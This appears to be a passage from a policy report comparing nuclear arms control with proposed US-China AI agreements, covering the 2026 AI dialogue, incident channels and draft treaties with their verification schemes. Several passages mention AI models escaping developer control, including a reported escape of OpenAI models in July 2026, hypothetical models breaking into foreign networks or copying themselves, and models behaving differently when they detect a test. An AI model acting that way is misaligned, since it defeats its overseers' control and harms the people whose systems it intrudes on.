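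Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood" that Truman would not give up his. The first claim describes a prisoner's dilemma, in which Stalin builds the bomb regardless of what Truman does. The second is also consistent with a trust game in which each leader correctly expected the other to stay armed. It is unclear which game they were in, because nobody tested what Stalin would do if Truman disarmed.

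The US government was not very eager either. It was bringing its soldiers home and wanted the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. Many officials also thought the Soviet Union would need a long time to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, close to the date implied by Bush and Conant's estimate. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the plan to fail, and that better policymaking would probably not have saved it. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, or roughly equal power between the two countries.

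The belief that the bomb was decisive gave the United States a reason to keep it and the Soviet Union a reason to build one. Yet the American monopoly brought much less than its supporters had hoped. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support international control in late 1945 after finding that the bomb was not helping him in talks with the Soviets. But the American stockpile was small, with fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and a monopoly with thousands might have turned out differently.

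### The test ban of 1963

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. The following June the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

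A scare alone does not explain the agreement. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns against the similar story that Hiroshima shocked leaders into seeing that they had to stop the spread of the bomb. Stalin responded to Hiroshima by speeding up his own programme. Cuba was different because both leaders had been frightened of the same thing at the same time, and each knew it.

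Even so, the crisis didn't resolve the main dispute, which was over inspections. Talks on banning all nuclear tests had begun in 1958 and stalled because the Americans wanted inspections to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, while Kennedy wanted at least seven. They settled the dispute by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could detect most other tests from outside the rival's territory, for instance by collecting fallout from the air, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

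The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. They also had something to gain at home, where parents were worried about fallout in milk. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By then Washington and Moscow both worried that more countries would get the bomb. In 1963 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, thought eight more might have it within ten years. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists them as China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel, and describes the "tacit partnership" the two superpowers formed to prevent the spread. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March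 1970.

| Article | Main content |
|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons do not hand them over or help others to get them |
| II | All other parties do not make or acquire them |
| III | Those other parties accept international safeguards on their nuclear material |
| IV | Every party may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those that can should help the rest |
| VI | All parties negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament |
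| IX | Only a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state |
| X | A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country like Sweden gave up the option of building a nuclear bomb. In return it got help with reactors, a promise of eventual disarmament, and some assurance that its neighbours would not build a bomb either. The preamble, in the English text printed in East Germany's Gesetzblatt (1969), includes the aim of ending the arms race "at the earliest possible date". The treaty contains no promise of military protection. West Germany and Japan got protection from their alliances with the United States, which probably did as much as the treaty to keep them from building bombs.

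The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, compare it with the accounts, and use seals and cameras to see whether any has moved. They mainly look for the loss of enough material to make one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium. For two decades inspectors concentrated on what governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a large secret programme. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives it wider access, but governments can decline to sign it.

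The inspection system under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is much closer to the Soviet proposals of 1947 than to Baruch's plan. Governments keep their nuclear plants, inspectors visit, and serious cases go to the Security Council, where the veto still applies. Individual states have sometimes carried out the swift punishment that Baruch wanted. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, which was then a party to the treaty.

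About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined, and neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, four built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, later dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, far fewer than people feared in the 1960s.

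Civilian nuclear help was the riskiest part of the bargain. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear explosion, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) finds the same pattern in other countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did not stop the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which went on to build tens of thousands more weapons. They first capped their own long-range missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers. In effect, the two rivals had agreed to limit everyone else, and most other countries accepted because they gained something too. For the United States and China, the NPT is therefore a better precedent for keeping dangerous AI from third parties than for restraining each other.

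### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when each superpower could devastate the other and both saw an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Shared vulnerability mattered more than equal strength, since the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when the treaty was signed in 1968.

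The United States and China can already devastate each other with nuclear weapons, but it's unclear whether those weapons would protect the one that fell behind in AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the value of nuclear weapons levels off. Once a country can strike back after any attack, another hundred warheads add little, so it can live with a treaty that is slightly unequal or that the other side slightly breaks. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious level at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage, so a government that believes the dominance claim would worry about even small breaches of an AI treaty.

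AI has not produced anything like the Cuban missile crisis. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 led Trump to talk about domestic controls, and December's encryption weaknesses gave the American government a secret it could use. An accident that threatened both countries without giving either an advantage would be a better basis for agreement.

AI limits are also harder to check than nuclear ones. A nuclear test in the atmosphere spreads fallout across borders, whereas a training run can be detected from outside mainly by its electricity use and heat. Unlike a stolen bomb, a model's stolen weights can be copied without limit, and a treaty that counted training runs would miss the copies.

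Advanced chips are the most promising equivalent of plutonium, because so few companies can make them. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe how Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading chips with machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. They still reject the comparison, because smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

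Their first two objections would have applied to nuclear controls too. In 1946 Baruch's advisers thought usable uranium was rare. Summerscales writes that by the 1950s prospectors had found far more, and owning all the mines was no longer practical. Governments concentrated instead on the few plants that could turn uranium into bomb material. This worked fairly well, although some countries got round it. The objection about algorithms is more serious, because a bomb needs roughly as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, whereas a limit on compute that was strict one year might be loose the next. Hatz also reports that hidden chips are harder to find than nuclear material because they give off no radiation.

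Private companies lead in AI, while governments owned nearly all nuclear technology in 1946. This complicates a treaty limiting AI but doesn't rule one out. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit privately owned chemical plants in many countries, including the United States. However, chemical companies did not have to give up their most valuable products, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI might have to under a cap on frontier AI.

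Much more money is also at stake with AI than there was with atomic energy. When Baruch spoke, nobody was earning much from atomic energy, and nuclear power still supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Sweden could give up the bomb and keep its reactors. With AI, the same model may write software for a bank and find weaknesses in a rival's networks, so a state that accepted a limit might lose some of the civilian benefit too. But access to AI is a bigger reward for joining an agreement than help with reactors was. The United States and China already offer AI to poorer countries, but mainly to win customers and influence, without asking for restraint in return.

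### What the critics would do instead

Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison raises false hopes and wastes effort. They would build on bodies that already set rules for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and national drug regulators. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) also rejects the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

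Aviation rules work partly because an airline that ignores them can't land in other countries. Common tests for AI could spread in a similar way if banks and hospitals refused to buy models that had not passed them. But a government that expected the next model to decide who rules the world would be unlikely to stop because of a testing requirement. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that premise. They see the strategic value of AI as rising gradually, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. They call superintelligence "an ambiguous and unproven concept", although they accept that a breakthrough could give its owner a lasting advantage. Much of the disagreement over which institution is right for AI is therefore about whether AI would bring dominance.

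Other scholars find parts of the analogy useful. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that some concepts from arms control can still help, and warns that unrestrained competition would spread unsafe technology faster. Hatz thinks the differences between nuclear technology and AI can also be instructive, because they show in advance that a copy of the IAEA would have difficulty with software. Many of the studies she reviews predict a patchwork of institutions, each with a narrow job.

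One proposal in her review, NPT+, would let only a limited number of states have the most advanced AI, set rules for how they use it and share the benefits with the rest. Like the NPT, it would have the weakness of dividing the world into those who may have the technology and those who may not. China would also have to concede more than the Soviet Union did under the NPT. The Soviet Union had little wish to give nuclear weapons away, but China would have to stop its companies from publishing their best open-weight models.

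## The United States–China AI dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less on AI than any of the nuclear treaties required. In 2026 they set up regular talks and promised to create a line for warning each other of incidents, but neither has promised to build less AI.

### Geneva and Lima

Officials from the two countries held their first meeting solely on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, while Joe Biden was president. The Americans complained that China was misusing the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects or rules, though each called the talks constructive. On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear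 weapons. Both governments published that commitment. It required little of them, since neither was known to be planning to give the decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance.

### The road to the September summit

Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had just published *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), which gave a reason to expect more from talks than in 2024. Models such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Chinese models would probably soon be able to do the same. People could misuse a model from either country to do catastrophic harm anywhere, so the two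 countries have a reason to talk whichever is ahead.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai in July. But the two leaders had agreed to talk two months earlier, so the partnerships can't have prompted that agreement.

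Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, led the American side and has himself come close to claiming that AI brings world dominance. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he told an audience that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Less than two weeks later he proposed that the two countries warn each other about dangerous AI incidents (TechSpot, *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*, 2026). The two positions are consistent, because a warning system does not reduce the American lead.

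Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had described the coming talks as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI. But China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within the eighth round of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). The trade setting helps because officials who also handle tariffs can offer something in exchange for restraint, but it also means that a trade dispute could stop the AI talks. China suspended unrelated talks, including military ones, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022.

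### Two versions of one agreement

On 25 September, as Xi's visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced a dialogue and an incident channel in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day.

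| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
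| Name of the technology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's sentences next to the American ones. China's State Council published the same sentences as the ministry. Apart from the name, the two governments describe almost the same deal. AI is the seventh of eight items on the Chinese list, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta.

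The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects" Trump's switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), and kept writing "AI". A treaty that used Trump's term would have to define it.

The two accounts of what Trump said differ more, though both may well be accurate. Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社) reported that he told Xi that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more. Reuters reported that he also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

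Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, immediately set a limit on the talks, writing that they could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China's list does not include this reservation.

Both governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News. China's ministry reported this separately from the AI item, as a plan to conclude a memorandum "as soon as possible". If one side's autonomous drone strayed into the other's ships, this military arrangement would probably be more useful than the AI channel.

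### Commitments that only one side reports

Bessent described the dialogue in more detail on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He also said each country should be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

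The testing plan does not appear in the September announcements. Xinhua covered the speech, but its report (Shi and Liu, 2026, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*) mentioned only the dialogue and its general aims. The omission is weak evidence that Beijing disagrees, since reporters leave out a lot. But so far the plan is an American expectation rather than a joint commitment.

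Even if China confirmed the plan, it would fall short of a shared testing standard. Engineers could compare methods for testing whether a model can break into computers, or whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. But neither government would have to test any model, show the other its results or hold back a model that failed. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) likewise points out that the dialogue does not commit anyone to slowing AI development.

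Ten days later, after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement covers far more decisions than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control". An officer who has one minute to approve 100 targets chosen by a machine would be involved in the decisions but have only 0.6 seconds to consider each one. The Chinese account of the meeting describes no specific mechanism, so the military commitment rests on Bessent's statement.

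Reports that the two sides had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI have even less support and are best treated as unconfirmed. Nothing like that appears in China's September list or in the White House's sentences on the dialogue, and there is no published text to show what the guardrails would forbid.

According to Vladimir Putin, the three leaders broadly agreed in Shenzhen to monitor certain uses of AI for security threats. That could mean sharing intelligence about terrorists who use AI, or each country monitoring its own companies and telling the others nothing. Trump had told the APEC summit hours earlier that he would not allow "globalist" regulation, so he is unlikely to have understood the agreement as a limit.

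### Did the November exchange take place?

Whether the two governments kept their promise depends on what they meant by an exchange. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), based on a report by the South Korean agency Yonhap, took this to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. In that case they kept the promise, because Xi raised AI there. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) wrote of the "next round", which sounds more like another session of officials. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, which fits either reading.

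By 5 December it was still unclear whether officials had met separately. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami later in December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year.

### What an incident channel does

If an American company lost control of a model during a test and the model started breaking into computers in China, Chinese security officials would see an intrusion from the United States. They couldn't tell whether it was an accident or an attack, and they might retaliate. A prompt warning would give them an explanation other than an attack and, if it included technical details, help them stop the damage.

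For this to work, the company has to notice the escape and tell its government, which has to decide to tell Beijing. Someone there has to receive the message, believe it and act on it. The governments have announced almost nothing about these steps.

It is unclear which incidents the channel would cover. Stan notes that the White House did not define them, although the American proposal before the summit covered those serious enough to threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what kind of notice each side would give. The escape of OpenAI's models in July might not have met the American threshold, yet a Chinese laboratory running similar tests would have learned something from it. OpenAI announced that incident publicly, so the channel would be most useful when a company does not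 disclose one.

The phrase "its models" is also hard to apply to models that anyone can download. If a criminal in a third country alters a Chinese open-weight model and uses it to attack American hospitals, Beijing may know less about the attack than Washington does, and the developer can't switch the model off.

Staffing is another gap. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would run the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Treasury can call a Chinese vice-premier about tariffs, but responding to a fast-moving intrusion requires engineers on duty in both countries. A direct line to Beijing also would not help much if companies reported slowly and Washington learned of the problem two weeks late. California's law on frontier AI, passed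 in 2025, gave developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it put lives in imminent danger.

A government that received an alert would want to ask questions and might want the other side to shut the model down, but neither government has promised to answer questions or shut down a model. The receiving government may also doubt the alert, because a government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could use the same channel to call it an accident.

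A government also has reasons not to send a warning, because it has to admit a failure and may reveal what its companies' models can do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that retaliation would cause 50 units of harm, while a warning would cause 2 through embarrassment and lost secrets. If silence carries a 10 percent chance that the rival misreads the intrusion and retaliates, the expected harm from silence is 5, so the government should send the warning. If the intrusion is so subtle that the chance is only 2 percent, the expected harm is 1, and the government will prefer to say nothing. A voluntary channel therefore suits accidents that the other side would have noticed anyway. A duty to report would help with accidents that are harder to detect, because a government that hid one would risk being caught violating that duty.

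The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December do not count as an incident even under a broad definition, because no model had misbehaved. It is not publicly known whether the US government told the Chinese government anything beforehand.

### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was in fact a teleprinter line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev. On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum that specified the line's equipment and cable route, and it opened on 30 August. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

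The hotline between Washington and Moscow was most useful when one side was about to do something the other might misread. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, in the eastern Mediterranean. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate.

The 1963 memorandum did not define an emergency either, so the AI channel could still work despite its vagueness. But the hotline could work without a definition because it connected two leaders who commanded the nuclear weapons and would recognize a crisis. A president doesn't control OpenAI's test servers and may not hear of a problem until engineers have spent days working out what happened.

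A better model for AI is the agreement on nuclear accidents that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in September 1971. It requires each country to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Washington and Beijing could likewise agree to notify each other of a few listed events, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. The Americans and Soviets took eight years to get from their hotline to the 1971 agreement.

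China's record with crisis lines is another reason for caution. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Chinese officials have tended to treat such conversations as a reward for good relations, whereas American officials want them most when relations are bad. If that has not changed, China could refuse to use the AI channel during a crisis.

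### A first step or a substitute

Supporters see the dialogue as a start. Kelly and colleagues, of the Institute for Security and Technology in California, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the summit's new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

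A practical argument also supports this view. Officials have to agree on which AI behaviour is dangerous to decide what counts as an incident, and on how to detect that behaviour to compare tests. Any treaty that capped dangerous systems would need the same definitions and tests, and would be much easier to write if engineers on both sides already used them.

Critics can argue that the talks let leaders show worried voters they are doing something about AI while the two countries compete as before. Washington tightened its chip controls a few days before Shenzhen, and China is still trying to replace American chips with its own. Kratsios said openly that the dialogue must not lead to global governance.

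The channel could even make racing slightly more attractive by reducing the damage from accidents. In the example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, a country gained 12 by accelerating alone and expected 15 in harm, so it preferred restraint if its rival also held back. If better warnings cut the expected harm to 11, the country would do better to accelerate regardless of what its rival did, and the trust game would become a prisoner's dilemma. The real effect is probably much smaller, because a warning would not stop a superintelligence that has escaped control. Leaders who regularly received accident reports might also conclude that the harm is greater than they had thought, which would make racing less attractive.

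Nuclear history doesn't clearly support either side. The partial test ban came less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, but the test-ban talks had begun five years earlier, and fear after the Cuban missile crisis helped produce both agreements. The hotline didn't prevent limits, but there is little evidence that it caused them.

The second view fits the record of 2026 better so far. Trump and Xi have agreed on things that don't slow either country's AI development, most plausibly because both fear accidents and misuse. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead explains why the United States wants to win, but not why he offered China a warning system. So the talks are poor evidence that fear of a rival's dominance leads to limits. They do show that two governments competing for the lead can cooperate on things that don't affect the competition.

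In Miami, the two leaders could publish a short list of incidents that each side must report and name the offices that will answer at any hour. These steps would test whether the dialogue can make progress, since neither would slow AI training. If the leaders can't agree on them, they are far from agreeing to a cap on development.

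## Draft treaties: checking compliance and sharing the gains

The agreements that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached leave both countries free to build any AI they like. Researchers outside government have worked out what a real limit would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most complete draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which has 15 articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to go catastrophically wrong. They admit that governments do not yet have the political will to sign the agreement.

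### The MIRI draft

The draft limits training, which it measures in operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs.

| Size of a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and it may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an older model | Ban |

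These limits are strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, used about three times the maximum training compute, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit. Companies could keep running those models but could not train better ones. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

The computation needed to train AI to a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, so the draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or reduce the computation needed to train it, as well as research on better AI chips. It exempts work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. The two kinds of research would be hard to separate, since a training method that a hospital laboratory invents for reading scans may also improve a general model.

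Chips are easier to control than ideas. Under the draft, anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips has to keep it in a declared building, though they still own it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Governments get 120 days to find and register these clusters of chips. They then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

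An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, runs the agreement and acts only when both agree. If someone suspects a secret project, the council can order an inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. But either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Bernard Baruch tried to remove this kind of veto from nuclear control in 1946. Scher and colleagues rely on spying and whistleblowers to compensate for the veto, and their draft offers asylum to people who report violations.

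Punishment starts with sanctions and can escalate to sabotage, seizure of chips or air strikes. Members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression. This resembles mutual assured AI malfunction, but the treaty would state which conduct could trigger an attack. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep the promise if foreign missiles hit one of its data centres.

Other countries have a reason to join because members may buy AI chips from one another almost freely, while outsiders normally get none. A member can leave with a year's notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had no such requirement, so North Korea could leave with everything it had built.

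The draft would end most American controls on chip sales to China, which Beijing has wanted for years. But China would then depend on the United States in a different way. The ban on chip research would stop China from catching up with Nvidia, and China would need American consent to buy chip-making machines.

### Plan A

The other detailed proposal, *AI 2040*, is a story published in July 2026 by the American non-profit AI Futures Project. It recommends a course of events, called Plan A, but does not claim to predict it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), *AI 2040* holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's linchpin.

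| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the deal | As soon as governments will sign | 2029 |
| Where development stops | Below the best models of 2025 | At the level of top human experts, in 2035 |
| Length of the halt | Until it is safe to go on, possibly decades | Five years |
| Research | Bans on work that advances general AI | Openness, so that others can see it |
| Switching off chips | Possible, if both powers agree | Either power can do it alone |

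*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists Plan A's hardware rules. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would all register and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell chips. Eventually, software on the chips would let the US or Chinese government stop the chips at any time.

Plan A asks governments to give up much less. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers". According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, economic growth in the scenario roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Voters might find that harder to accept than a halt.

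Stopping later also makes inspection harder. Scher and colleagues point out that once a model can do AI research by itself, restricting training is no longer enough. Inspectors would also have to watch what finished models do, which is much more intrusive. Under Plan A, models of that kind would be in use by 2035.

A critique also titled *AI 2040* calls the plan half a deal, because it explains how governments would see what everyone's chips are doing but not how they would make decisions together. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a broken promise but cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the deal as leaders and relative power change. The switch partly answers this, since a country that left the deal could lose its computing power. But a government could also use the switch as a weapon, halting a rival's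 data centres in an unrelated quarrel, which could do enormous damage if hospitals and banks depend on those chips.

Another safeguard in the plan, described in *5 Plan A scenarios*, is to put the computing power in countries outside the deal, with armed forces watching, so that neither side could seize it without a fight. But the United States and China would have to trust a third country with their most valuable machines, and the host would gain a great deal of influence over both.

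### How inspectors would check

**Finding the chips.** Inspectors would compare each country's register with the sales records of Nvidia and other suppliers. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect the power lines and the heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), teams could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

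Smuggling makes the count less reliable. By one estimate, between 100,000 and one million H100s have reached China illegally. Even 100,000 would be enough to fill 100 hidden sites with 1,000 chips each.

TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, so inspectors could track nearly all new ones from a few factories. China's own chip industry would need separate monitoring.

Training an AI model sends far more data between chips than running a finished one does, so inspectors could require connections between chips that are too slow to train a large model but fast enough to serve a company's customers. They could also measure electricity use and repeat a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the location of computing power and its division between training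 and use among the things states can check now or soon.

**Protecting secrets.** A data centre under inspection may also hold medical records, military plans and trade secrets. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take away data and allows fewer foreign visits to sensitive sites. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose that governments install simple monitoring hardware in data centres and build one neutral data centre that both sides have examined. The neutral centre could check the evidence privately and report only whether a country had kept the rules.

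Harack and colleagues, a group led from Oxford University, also judge which agreements governments could verify.

| Agreement | Today | After five years of serious work |
|---|---|---|
| Share chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
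| Regulate AI weapons | Hardly at all | To a limited extent |

The "no" for data centres seems to contradict the MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues think would work if governments adopted it now. Aaron Scher contributed to both studies, which differ mostly over secrecy. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and spy agencies will use AI and that any checks must protect their secrets. The MIRI draft calls for foreign inspectors inside data centres and for switching off any chips they cannot check. A government frightened enough of superintelligence might accept this, but an agency that uses AI to read its rivals' messages would oppose it.

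The five years of work could begin without a treaty. Fudenberg and Koh mention that more than 1,300 computer scientists have signed an open letter urging Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing frontier AI. Funding these tools would not commit a government to a treaty, but without them, a future president who wanted a treaty would have to wait years for one that inspectors could enforce.

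### How long cheating takes

Inspectors have to find a secret project early enough for someone to stop it before it succeeds. Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could exceed the maximum of 10²⁴ operations and set a target date for registering each size.

| Computing power, in H100s | Time to reach the limit | Registration by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
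| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

With 1,000 chips, inspectors would have less than two days to spare. If they found the site on day 20, the training run would already be over. A cluster of 100,000 chips could exceed the limit within hours, but it is much too big to hide, so inspectors could already be on site when the treaty took effect.

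But a developer who breaks the limit may still be far from building superintelligence. Suppose a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need 32 years, so inspectors who took a year to find it would do so long before it finished. If the research ban failed, however, and better methods cut the number of operations threefold each year, then after five years the same cluster would need only 48 days. Inspectors who took a year would find it more than ten months too late.

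Nobody knows how many operations superintelligence would take, so the figure of 10²⁷ is only an illustration. But it shows why Scher and colleagues insist on restricting research, the hardest part of their draft to enforce. They estimate that the leading AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview. Interviews might uncover a large secret programme, but they are much less likely to uncover a few clever people with an idea.

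### What the first cheat gains

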